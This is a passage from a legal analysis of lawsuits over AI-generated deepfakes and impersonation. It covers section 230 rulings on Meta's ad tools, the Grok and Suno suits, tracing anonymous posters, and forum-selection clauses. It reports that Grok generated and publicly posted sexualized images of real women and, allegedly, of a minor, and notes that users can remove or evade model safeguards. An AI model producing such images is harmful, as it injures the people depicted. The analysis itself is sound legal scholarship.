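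The comparison fails because Roommates.com displayed what people had typed, whereas an image generator turns a short prompt into a face, a body and a room that the user never supplied. At a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that a system that writes poetry does more than select or digest other people's content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI, although courts give little weight to what legislators say decades later. Villanueva finds a closer analogy in a Fourth Circuit case about a company that sold reports based on public records. The court refused to apply section 230 where the company's own processing had allegedly introduced errors.

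Whether a developer is protected probably depends on what makes a particular fake unlawful. Courts in the Ninth Circuit ask whether the company contributed materially to the illegality, not just to the content. If a customer uploads a stranger's voice and writes the script, the customer has supplied nearly everything that makes the clip unlawful, and the developer has a fair argument for protection. If a user asks for a sexualized picture of a real woman, the developer has a weaker argument, because the picture itself is unlawful and the model made it. Lovo would have no argument, because it chose the voices.

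### Advertising tools in *Forrest* and *Bouck*

The main rulings so far concern tools that Meta gives its advertisers. A state judge dismissed Forrest's original complaint in 2022, mostly because of section 230, according to *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* on Eric Goldman's blog. Forrest then amended the complaint, and Meta moved the case to federal court.

The amended complaint describes software that combines an advertiser's pictures, video and text differently for each viewer, and another tool that uses generative AI to add music, adjust visuals or animate them. Pitts did not find that these tools made Meta a content provider. Section 230 is a defense, so Meta had to show that the complaint itself put its protection beyond dispute, and it could not. Pitts noted that Forrest had not clearly explained how the tools worked or what they added to the advertisements.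 Meta can raise the defense again once there is evidence.

Pitts also let a negligence claim proceed and dismissed three others. He rejected Forrest's argument that section 230 does not apply to harm in Australia, reasoning that the statute limits liability in American courts wherever the harm took place.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* had believed the advertisements. They say that well-known financial figures, including Savita Subramanian of Bank of America, seemed to be sponsoring investment groups on WhatsApp, which Meta also owns. In the groups, scammers persuaded them to buy shares in a small Chinese company, China Liberal Education Holdings, while accomplices sold 240 million shares. The share price fell from $7.90 to 15 cents, and the plaintiffs say they lost more than $300 million.

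On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under section 230. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, reprints much of his order. The plaintiffs' best evidence concerned Advantage+ Creative, a tool that rewrites advertisers' text and alters their images. When a Reuters journalist asked it for an advertisement about earning 10% a week, it added its own pitches, including one addressed to people "living paycheck to paycheck". Seeborg thought that scammers may have inspired such language but that Meta had created it. Section 230 lets a service "structure the information provided by users" but not create that information. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on Tushnet's blog, highlights the quoted phrase.

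Seeborg also found that Meta may have known about the fraud. He reasoned that the advertisements were so absurd that a jury could infer actual knowledge from their passing Meta's review. Meta replied that the review was largely automated. Seeborg called this response "confounding" because Meta had chosen to automate the review. He added that Meta may have learned of the fraud even earlier, when a scammer asked its tool for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns.

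This is the most debatable part of the order. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), criticizes as superficial Seeborg's treatment of when a machine "knows" something. The Supreme Court set a much stricter standard for liability in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where it refused to hold platforms liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because they knew that the group behind it used their services. That case arose under a federal terrorism statute, so it does not control California law. Still, under Seeborg's reasoning, a company that uses software to screen millions of advertisements could be accused of knowing about every obvious fake.

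If the text is Meta's own, the plaintiffs may not need to prove that it knew about the false advertising. Baran and colleagues point out that someone who aids false advertising must know about it to be liable, while the advertiser can be directly liable under the Lanham Act without intent to deceive. Investors could not bring that claim because they have no commercial interest in Meta's advertising, but a financial adviser whom the advertisements impersonate might be able to.

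### What the impersonated advisers lacked

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, brought by financial professionals whose faces appeared in similar advertisements. They alleged that Meta reviewed the advertisements and targeted them at receptive users. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), Seeborg treated this as help with distribution, which section 230 protects. The scammers alone had decided to use the plaintiffs' likenesses.

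Smith, Mottahed and Fisher (2026), in *How to Survive a Section 230 Defense*, suggest that the advisers could use *Bouck* as a guide when they amend their complaint, but this may not be enough. A tool that writes "steady weekly income" contributes to the lie that cost investors their money, but the wrong to the adviser is the use of her face. If the scammer uploaded her photograph and Meta's tool only wrote the slogan, Meta can argue that it contributed nothing to the impersonation. Her claim would be stronger if the tool had altered or animated her picture.

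*Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that Meta was again seeking dismissal after the plaintiffs conceded a key point. At a hearing in what appears to be the same case, the judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

The investors' success did not last either. Meta moved to dismiss again under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 law that blocks large state-law class actions over false statements connected with trades in listed securities. Meta argued that if it had helped write the advertisements, the suit was about its own false statements to investors. The plaintiffs replied that the advertisements had only led them into the chat groups and had never mentioned the shares. Seeborg agreed with Meta in the Northern District of California's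 *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026), reasoning that the plaintiffs would not have bought the shares without the fake endorsements.

Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason, and the investors have appealed (Mealey's, *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta*, 2026). Goldman doubts that the *Bouck* plaintiffs will try again under federal securities law, which makes such claims hard to plead and harder to win against Meta.

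The 1998 law bars only suits on behalf of more than 50 people over nationally traded securities. It does not stop an investor who lost $200,000 from suing alone, and it does not affect suits over fake endorsements of cookware or diet pills, or Forrest's suit over his own identity. But it blocks the class actions that investors who each lost a few thousand dollars need.

### Evidence about a company's own tools

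*Forrest* has gone further than the other cases, but its outcome may depend on records that no longer exist. To show that Meta's software shaped a particular advertisement, Forrest needs data on how the finished advertisement looked. In August 2026, Judge Pitts found that Meta had failed to keep this data although it could have, and that it had been required to preserve evidence since 2019. Cyber Daily reports that he called Meta's explanation for the delay "simply not credible". Jurors are to treat the missing records as showing that the advertisements used Meta's tools.

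Pitts found gross negligence rather than an intent to hide evidence, according to *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026), an AFP report carried by B360. The sanction does not settle whether the tools contributed to the illegal part of the advertisements, and no jury has heard the case. But it removes much of the advantage Meta had as the only party with the records.

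On the day of Pitts's ruling, the Ninth Circuit made it harder for platforms to escape such cases early. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a suit by states over the effect of Meta's services on young users, Nguyen (2026) held for a panel that a company cannot immediately appeal a ruling that denies it section 230 protection and generally has to wait for a final judgment. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that services of all sizes will now have to fight long and costly suits over what their users say.

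The objection is reasonable for a small forum that hosts other people's posts. Because of the ruling, a victim of impersonation who defeats a motion to dismiss now gets discovery and a real prospect of settlement. The ruling will probably also delay appeals court decisions on whether section 230 covers generated output, because companies that settle do not appeal.

### The exception for intellectual property

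Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", no matter who made the fake. This is why eBay could not use it against Tiffany, and the exception should also cover a false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act. It probably does not cover false advertising claims under the same Act, since the Ninth Circuit held in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019) that such a claim must itself involve intellectual property to qualify.

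Courts disagree about whether the exception includes state rights of publicity. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued companies that provided web hosting and payment services to sites with stolen pictures of its models. The Ninth Circuit read "intellectual property" to mean federal intellectual property only. It reasoned that Congress wanted to protect the internet from widely varying state laws, and that exposing websites to all of them would defeat that purpose.

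The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television newscaster, had found that a dating advertisement on Facebook used a photograph of her from a store's security camera. The court held 2–1 that "any law" includes state law, and that Pennsylvania's publicity statute counts as an intellectual property law because it protects the commercial value of a person's identity.

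*Hepp* seems the better reading, because elsewhere in section 230 Congress wrote "Federal" or "State" when it meant only one of them. The Ninth Circuit's concern is still practical, since a platform with users everywhere would have to consider every state's publicity law before it ran an advertisement. For now, an actor who sues a platform in Los Angeles over a user's fake endorsement cannot use the exception for a section 3344 claim, while a newscaster who sues in Philadelphia can use it for a claim under Pennsylvania's statute.

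New York plaintiffs face a different obstacle because the state's publicity law began as a privacy law after the Roberson case, and section 50 still describes the right as one of privacy. In *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre USA* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed a model's claims against Amazon and other retailers over her picture on their sites, partly because a right to privacy is not intellectual property. On that reasoning, even a court that follows *Hepp* could deny a New York victim the intellectual property exception. The legislature could fix this by adding a property right, but courts might then ask whether a victim with no commercial reputation has any property to protect.

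A plaintiff can defeat a section 230 defense and still lose the case. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that a platform's recommendations are its own speech and so fall outside section 230. *Courts Are Echoing The Third Circuit's Repeal of Section 230*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas, used this ruling against Meta in a suit over fake endorsements of CBD products. In *Huckabee v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the District of Delaware agreed that section 230 did not protect Meta, but it dismissed his claims for invasion of privacy, unjust enrichment and violation of Arkansas's publicity statute because he had not alleged everything they require.

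### The Grok suits

xAI, which makes Grok, belongs to the same corporate group as the social network X. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to turn photographs of women into sexualized images, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The law firm Berger Montague sued xAI in January 2026 on behalf of a South Carolina woman it calls Jane Doe. According to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), she had posted an ordinary photograph of herself and found a sexualized version the next morning. X at first refused to remove the sexualized image, then took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. The complaint cites estimates that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days and that 41% to 65% of them were sexualized. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with xAI's founder Elon Musk, had sued a week earlier in New York over similar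 images, and the parties first fought over which court should hear her case.

Both women argue that Grok is a defective product. Baldocchi explains in *Defective by Design?* that under New York law a plaintiff must show that the seller marketed a product whose design was not reasonably safe and that the design was a substantial factor in the injury. The jury weighs the product's usefulness against its dangers. In her complaint, Doe alleges that xAI did not properly use safeguards that its competitors use: removing sexual material from training data, testing by outside experts before release, blocking certain prompts, and checking finished images before anyone sees them.

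The theory avoids the hardest parts of the older claims, since Doe does not have to be famous or prove that xAI knew who she was. It may also avoid section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously, because the claim concerned Snap's design and not anyone's message. In 2025 the same court rejected design claims against the dating app Grindr because it thought they were really about users' communications. Doe's case looks closer to *Lemmon*, since the harmful image came from the product.

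Product liability law was developed for things like ladders and brakes, though. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to readers who became severely ill after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia, because the ideas in a book are not a product. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, to the extent that they concerned the app's design. Strict liability also usually requires physical injury or property damage, whereas Doe alleges distress, damage to her reputation and about five hours of unpaid time off work. Her negligence claim could face a similar objection, but California courts are somewhat more willing to compensate serious distress in negligence.

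Doe also claims that Grok is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. This claim appeals to Doe because a court could order xAI to fix the system for everyone, not just pay her. Judges worry that the theory could turn any widely harmful product into a nuisance. Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in 2021 when it threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, but a California appeals court has upheld nuisance liability for companies that promoted lead paint for homes.

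For her publicity claims, Doe must show that xAI used her likeness commercially. She argues that the ability to make such images sold subscriptions, and that on January 8 xAI responded to the outcry by limiting image features on X to paying users. This resembles Forrest's argument about engagement, but it is weaker for any single woman because subscribers may have paid for the ability to alter photographs of women in general, and hardly anyone paid because of Doe. Section 3344 also requires knowing use. xAI could say that nobody there had heard of Doe before she complained, and she could answer, as Seeborg did to Meta, that a company cannot plead ignorance on the ground that it gave the job to software.

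Doe's defamation claim treats the image as xAI's own statement. Grok posted it from its own account, which makes it hard to call xAI a mere host. But a defamatory image has to convey something false as fact, and viewers who saw that a chatbot had posted this one might have realized it was fake. Doe says the image carried no label, and a copy shared elsewhere would not show where it came from. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement, but a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

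A plaintiff who persuades a court that output is the company's own speech may also give the company a First Amendment defense. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. The defense would be weak for sexualized images of private people made without their consent, but much stronger for a satirical picture of a senator.

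### The Suno suits

Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes a class action in which musicians allege that Suno itself extracts and exploits the attributes that identify them. If this claim of direct use succeeds, Isbell does not need to prove that Suno knew which users were asking for songs in his style.

A claim that Suno merely helps its users would be harder. Some users may deliberately get around Suno's filter for artists' names, but under the rule in *Tiffany*, Suno's general awareness of this would probably not be enough to make it liable. The musicians would have a stronger case under that rule if they showed Suno a specific prompt that produced a recognizable imitation and Suno left it working. However, the identity claims rest on state publicity law, and courts have not settled whether the *Tiffany* rule applies there.

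The owners of Elvis Presley's rights sued the AI music generator Suno in a California federal court on November 6. Henderson (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* that they filed nearly 50 recorded examples of alleged infringement. They are suing under copyright law and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices and likenesses and can make some developers of cloning tools liable. Suno pointed to its filter and said it also works with other companies to screen uploaded audio and lyrics.

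If Suno invoked section 230, the choice of California could matter, because under *CCBill* the Tennessee claim would not fall within the intellectual-property exception. The estate would then have to show that the songs are partly Suno's creation. That should not be difficult when Suno's software composes and sings them, but it would be harder if a user had uploaded a Presley recording and asked for small changes.

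The estate also wants Suno to destroy unauthorized copies of Presley's works, including those in its datasets. Deleting a recording from a dataset does not remove what a trained model has already learned from it. If Suno's models can produce Presley's voice, they could still do so after a court order that covered only the copies. To stop the imitation, the company might have to retrain the models or block the output.

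### Models anyone can download

xAI and Suno run their models on computers they control, so they can refuse a prompt, close an account or trace an image to a customer. A developer who publishes a model's files for download gives up these powers. The user runs a copy at home without an account, and the developer cannot recall it. Such models are easy to find.

A direct claim against the developer of a general model is weak because the developer has usually not used the victim's identity. A claim for helping the impostor is not much stronger. The trademark rule applies to a company that keeps supplying someone it knows to be infringing, so it does not fit a developer who has never heard of the impostor and has no continuing supply to stop. The Supreme Court's copyright cases support the same conclusion. In 1984 it held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders, because people could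 use them for many lawful purposes. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) it held that file-sharing companies could be liable because they had promoted their software as a way to infringe. A voice model can narrate audiobooks or restore the speech of someone who has lost it, so its developer is probably safe unless the advertising invites people to clone celebrities.

In a design claim, a plaintiff could argue that the developer should have filtered the training data or built in a refusal to imitate real people. But skilled users can remove some safeguards by training the model further, and manufacturers are often not liable when someone else has substantially altered the product. The plaintiff could reply that the alteration was foreseeable, and a jury might agree if the developer had skipped inexpensive precautions that would have been hard to undo.

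When someone adapts a general model to imitate one person, for example by training it on an actress's photographs, and puts the result online, a court could more easily find that the uploader used her identity or at least encouraged others to do so. The file has one obvious purpose, and the uploader chose the victim. However, the uploader is often anonymous. The site that hosts the file has a section 230 defense against most state claims, subject to the split over *CCBill* and *Hepp*. Pressure from payment companies can work faster than a lawsuit. In 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned material depicting real people after its payment processors objected.

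Businesses that build paid services on free models are more promising defendants. The operator of an app for making explicit images of classmates may not have built any of the underlying technology, but it chose that purpose, advertises it and charges for it, so it cannot easily claim to offer a neutral tool. Many such operators hide their names or work from abroad, so a victim with a strong claim may still not know whom to sue.

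## Identifying the defendant and choosing the court

A victim can start a lawsuit knowing only an account name. She then has to use the court process to find out who owns the account, deliver the complaint to that person, and show that the court has power over them. If she sues a developer or a platform instead, she knows the defendant's name, but the company's terms of service may determine where she must sue or keep her out of court.

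### From an account name to a person

The victim should first save the evidence, preferably before reporting the account, because a platform that removes an account may later delete the records that identify its owner. This evidence includes the original file, screenshots, the page's address, and the exact time of the post. A lawyer can ask the platform to keep its records, but a company outside the lawsuit generally has no duty to do so until it receives a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence.

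The victim files a complaint against "John Doe" and adds the real name once she learns it. State court is often safer because some federal judges dismiss state-law claims against a Doe whose home state is unknown.

The deadline for suing keeps running while a plaintiff tries to identify the defendant. California lets a plaintiff who genuinely did not know the defendant's name add it later, and gives her three years to serve the complaint. New York allows a late substitution only if she described the defendant well enough and tried hard to identify him, and it normally gives her 120 days to serve the complaint. Since a plaintiff in New York has only one year to bring a publicity claim, she can easily lose it by spending ten months trying to trace the account herself.

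Normally neither side can demand evidence until both have met to plan discovery, and a plaintiff cannot hold that meeting if she does not know who the defendant is. She therefore asks the judge for permission to subpoena the platform early. Federal judges want her to show that her claim is plausible and that she has no easier way to identify the defendant.

### The free-speech test

Platforms often resist these subpoenas because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. Without some check, a company could sue its critics just to find out which of them work for it. Many state courts follow *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), in which a New Jersey software company wanted Yahoo to identify people who had criticized it on a message board. The Digital Media Law Project's *Legal Protections for Anonymous Speech in New Jersey* describes the appeals court's five steps. The plaintiff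 must try to notify the poster and allow time for a response, identify the exact statements, state a valid claim, and produce evidence for each element of it. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the poster's right to stay anonymous. Dendrite lost because it had not shown that the posts harmed it.

Maryland's highest court adopted nearly the same steps in *Independent Newspapers, Inc. v. Zebulon J. Brodie*. Delaware's Supreme Court shortened the list in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). According to Skadden's *Trends In Protection Of Anonymous Online* (2018), the Delaware court kept the notice and evidence requirements and treated the other steps as already part of the evidence requirement. In New York, an appeals court protected an anonymous speaker in 2024 after a Stanford law clinic urged it to use the *Dendrite* factors. The clinic mainly argued that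 nobody can undo an unmasking if the claim later turns out to be unfounded, according to Stanford Law School's *NY Appellate Court Protects Anonymous Speech Following Juelsgaard Clinic Brief* (2024).

A plaintiff with a real case can pass the test. The publicist Stephanie Jones, suing for defamation in New York, asked a court to make Meta and Pinterest identify the people behind several anonymous accounts. According to Midpage's *Jones v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the court presumed that the First Amendment protected the account information, but found that Jones and her firm had made out a case of defamation. As private figures, they did not have to show that the speakers knew the statements were false.

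A victim of AI impersonation should often do better than Dendrite did, because her sworn statement that she never said the words in a clip is good evidence that the clip is fake. The poster's state of mind is harder to prove. California's section 3344 requires knowing use, and she can hardly prove what the poster knew before she learns who the poster is. In *Cahill*, the court excused a public figure from proving the speaker's state of mind at this stage, and judges in impersonation cases should do the same.

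It would be better to vary the test for unmasking anonymous speakers with the type of speech than to drop it for digital replicas. Some people would drop it because they think a fake has no free-speech value, but a senator could then sue over an obvious satire just to learn who made it. The Ninth Circuit suggested varying the test in 2011, in a dispute between two businesses, where it thought *Cahill* was too strict for commercial speech. Under this approach, a fake endorsement of diet pills would get little protection, and a court would apply the full test to a satirical video.

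### Tracing the user

If the subpoena succeeds, the platform may hand over a name, an email address, a phone number and the IP addresses the user logged in from. The name is often false. If the user bought ads, the payment card is more useful because a bank has usually checked who owns it. Federal law generally prevents platforms from disclosing the contents of private messages in a civil case.

An internet address identifies only the company that provided the connection, so the victim needs another subpoena to learn the customer's name. A cable company needs a court order to disclose the name and must notify the customer first. Many providers delete the records linking addresses to customers within months. Some assign one address to many customers at once, so the victim needs the exact time of the login. If the user connected through a service that hides addresses, the victim may be unable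 to trace them further.

Even a successful trace identifies only the person who pays for the internet connection. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit rejected a copyright claim against the operator of an adult foster care home because residents and visitors could have used his internet service. The same problem arises in a household where several people share a connection.

For sexual images of children, the police are the better route because they can demand records without passing the *Dendrite* test. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes xAI as saying that its reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children led to at least 244 arrests in 2026. But one victim alleges that xAI did not respond when investigators asked for the internet addresses and generated images that would have quickly identified her stepfather. A private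 plaintiff with a civil subpoena is unlikely to get a faster response.

### The quick subpoena for copyright owners

Copyright owners can identify a user without filing a lawsuit. Under section 512(h) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, the owner gives the clerk of a federal court a copy of the takedown notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement that the owner wants the name only to protect the copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk issues the subpoena, and no judge reviews it unless someone objects.

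Courts disagree about how much protection a user has at that point. The Media Law Resource Center's *Digital Review Dec 2025 Jan 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court in Maryland refused to cancel such a subpoena to the domain registrar GoDaddy, and calls the case another example of the DMCA being used to get around the usual protections for anonymity. In another case, a TikTok creator subpoenaed Reddit to identify someone who had posted a 27-second clip of one of his livestreams above a paragraph of criticism. The court canceled the subpoena on free-speech grounds, according to Internet Cases' *Court will not allow TikTok creator to identify anonymous Redditor*.

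Few impersonation victims can use this route, because nobody owns a copyright in a face or a voice. A woman whose selfie someone altered with Grok probably can, since she took the photograph. If a friend had taken it, the friend would own the copyright. She must also swear to use the name only to protect her copyright, so it is risky to then use it to sue for violation of her right of publicity. Appeals courts have also held that the section does not cover companies that merely carry internet traffic, so if Reddit or X has only the poster's internet address, she still needs a John Doe suit.

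The owner of a photograph has a quicker way to find the impostor than the person in it. Congress could extend the procedure to people who swear that a replica depicts them without their consent. The Reddit case shows the risk that someone could use the procedure to unmask a critic, because a clerk does not check the requester's motive. Requiring a judge's approval would reduce that risk but slow the procedure.

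### Defendants abroad

Tracing may lead to someone in another country, as it did when Andrew Forrest's investigators looked into the fake Facebook advertisements. The plaintiff then has to deliver the complaint there. More than 80 countries belong to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty under which a government office in the defendant's country delivers the papers, which can take many months. If the defendant's address is unknown, the treaty does not apply and a federal judge can approve another method. In 2002, the Ninth Circuit approved delivery by email to an internet gambling business in Costa Rica. Judges disagree about whether they can allow email to defendants in countries such as China that object to delivery by post.

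The court also needs personal jurisdiction, which means power over the defendant. The Constitution requires the defendant to have created some connection with the state where the court sits. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that it is not enough for the plaintiff to live in the state and feel the harm there. A scammer who phones a father in Ohio in his son's voice has clearly created a connection with Ohio, but a stranger in Europe who posts an explicit replica of an Ohio woman on a public website may not have.

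If no single state has jurisdiction over a foreign defendant, a federal court hearing a federal claim can base jurisdiction on the defendant's connections with the whole country. A celebrity can use this rule to sue a foreign pill seller for false endorsement under federal law, but not if she brings only a publicity claim under state law.

### What a default judgment is worth

Many foreign defendants and some American ones ignore the suit. The court can then enter a default judgment. The judge accepts the facts in the complaint as true, except the amount of loss, which the plaintiff must still prove. Such a judgment is easy to win but hard to collect. Even a defendant in the United States may refuse to pay, as Steve Kramer says he will over the Biden robocalls.

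No general treaty in force requires other countries to honor American civil judgments. English courts, for instance, normally refuse to enforce a default judgment against someone who was not in the United States when the suit began and never accepted the American court's authority. The plaintiff would have to sue again in England.

A judgment is easier to collect when the defendant keeps money with an American payment company, marketplace or cryptocurrency exchange. Brand owners regularly sue hundreds of foreign online sellers at once in Chicago and persuade judges to freeze their accounts before the sellers hear of the case. Judges can do this because trademark law lets the winner claim the infringer's profits. A celebrity could try the same with a false endorsement claim. A deceived buyer has a harder time, because in 1999 the Supreme Court barred federal judges from using their general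 powers to freeze assets for an ordinary damages claim. She would have to rely on narrower state rules for seizing property before judgment.

The victim may care more about removing the fake than about money, but a default judgment against the poster does not necessarily bind the platform. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a default judgment over a Yelp review, along with an order requiring Yelp to remove it. California's Supreme Court threw out the order because of section 230. Platforms sometimes remove material voluntarily when they see a judgment, and that may be the main benefit of a default judgment against an unreachable poster.

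### Terms of service that choose the court

Victims can easily find and serve companies like xAI and X, but many have accounts with them, and the account terms can restrict where they sue. X's terms used to require lawsuits in California. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024), since November 2024 the terms have required suits in the federal Northern District of Texas or the state courts of Tarrant County, both far from X's headquarters in Bastrop.

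The company has not explained the choice. Nolan (2026) reports in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex* that Republican presidents appointed 10 of the district's 11 active judges, and that the district assigns cases by the division where the plaintiff files, not at random. One of the judges, Reed O'Connor, has owned stock in Musk's company Tesla. He has stepped aside from at least one Musk case but has sometimes declined to do so. In KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, Eric Goldman calls the clause "a form of judge shopping".

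A company can fairly want one court so that it doesn't have to defend itself all over the country, but that doesn't explain why X chose a court far from its own offices. A plaintiff who raises this objection will still struggle, because courts enforce a valid forum-selection clause unless doing so would be unreasonable. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), the Supreme Court told trial judges to give such clauses controlling weight in nearly every case and to disregard the plaintiff's own convenience. MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025) reports that a California judge transferred a dispute between X and an AI company because the plaintiffs had not shown "grave inconvenience". Transfer can also change the law that applies, since under *Atlantic Marine* the new court uses its own rules for choosing between states' laws.

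The best defense is therefore to deny that there was ever a contract. Under California law, as the Ninth Circuit (2026) restated it in August, an online notice beside a button can bind a user if it is reasonably conspicuous and the user then does something that shows agreement. The Grok suits have had different results under this approach.

| Case | Decided | What the company relied on | Result |
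|---|---|---|---|
| *Eliza Labs v. X Corp.* | October 2025 | Plaintiffs conceded seeing the terms | Clause enforced |
| *Doe v. X Corp.* | November 2025 | Blue links near the buttons, and a month-long banner about new terms | Clause enforced |
| *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* | June 2026 | Plaintiff conceded seeing the terms | Clause enforced |
| *Skaggs v. X.AI* | August 2026 | Gray notice at the bottom of two dark screens | Transfer refused |
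| *Doe v. X.AI* | September 2026 | A "Got it" button, and continued use of X | Transfer refused |

### *St. Clair*

Ashley St. Clair filed her suit over Grok's images in a New York state court, and xAI moved it to federal court. Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026) reports that the judge immediately asked why the case should not go to Texas, and that he denied her request for an emergency order but told xAI to explain why he should not grant one later.

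St. Clair argued that X's terms did not apply to her claims because she was suing over images that other people had made of her without her consent, which had nothing to do with her own use of the platform. The argument has force because Grok could have made the same images if she had never opened an account, and she would then have been free to sue in New York. But she had conceded seeing the terms, and on June 23 the judge sent the case to Texas.

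She petitioned the Second Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order that appeals courts reserve for serious errors by a trial judge. The trial judge refused to delay the transfer in the meantime because he thought her petition was unlikely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). The petition was still pending on July 8, and it is unclear whether the Second Circuit has since ruled.

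xAI had meanwhile sued St. Clair in Texas for breaking the terms of service by filing in New York. The case went to O'Connor. In April she asked him to dismiss it, calling it "jurisdictional bullying", as Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* records. In August xAI asked the court to keep the suit alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*, and there is no public sign of a decision yet.

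This second suit may worry other victims more than the transfer does. A transfer already gives xAI the court named in the clause. If xAI can also recover damages for the first filing, a victim who sues in the wrong court, perhaps because she honestly believes the terms do not cover her, could owe money to the company that made the images.

The same terms can also work against the user who made the images. In July xAI sued one of its users in the Northern District of Texas, and Techdirt reports that the company wants him to cover what his victims' lawsuits cost it. xAI is unlikely to collect much from an individual, and an order that he pay would not excuse the company from any liability of its own.

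### *Skaggs* and *Doe v. X.AI*

In a privacy case, Austin Skaggs accuses xAI of passing what users typed into Grok to third parties. xAI asked to move the case to Texas, and on August 13 Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused because the two screens on which Skaggs had supposedly agreed did not give him proper notice.

According to PPC Land, the sign-up page was black, with four buttons for different ways of joining. Below them was a line for people who already had an account, then empty space, and at the very bottom a gray notice that anyone who continued agreed to the terms. xAI called this "a prominent banner". Freeman answered that a new user would probably stop reading at the line meant for existing users, and that white links in light gray text hardly stand out. The chat page also had its notice at the bottom. xAI claimed this notice was directly beneath the query box, but Freeman wrote,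 "Nothing is directly beneath the query box except a lot of empty space."

Freeman did think that someone who chose to open an account and confided in Grok for months should expect some terms to apply, but xAI lost because of its page design. She distinguished *St. Clair* because St. Clair had conceded seeing the terms. Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, expects xAI to appeal the ruling and calls the needed changes trivially easy. Requiring users to tick a box would probably be enough, so *Skaggs* mainly helps people who joined through the old screens.

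*Doe v. X.AI*, the class action that Berger Montague filed in California, tested whether the clause could be enforced against victims of Grok's images. By the summer of 2026 it had four plaintiffs. xAI argued that the three who used X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about new terms and kept using the site. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the company had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not specified which plaintiff saw which screen. One of the three had joined in 2009, when the terms did not yet bind users to later versions.

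The fourth plaintiff is in a different position because nobody alleges that she uses X or that her father, who she says used Grok to alter images of her as a minor, shared the images there. A contract normally binds only people who agreed to it. Courts make exceptions for outsiders closely tied to a contract, such as a company's owner, but being the subject of a picture does not create that kind of tie.

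xAI also wanted the case paused during related criminal proceedings. Judge Casey Pitts, who also has Forrest's case, refused both requests on September 28, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The plaintiffs can therefore continue in San José. The ruling does not bind other judges, and by xAI's count three in the same district had already enforced X's Texas clause.

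### Arbitration and class-action waivers

An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, usually with limited discovery and almost no appeal. Companies often combine it with a waiver that stops customers from suing as a class. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that federal law protects such waivers even where a state considers them unfair. In 2013 it enforced one even though proving each plaintiff's claim would have cost far more than the claim was worth.

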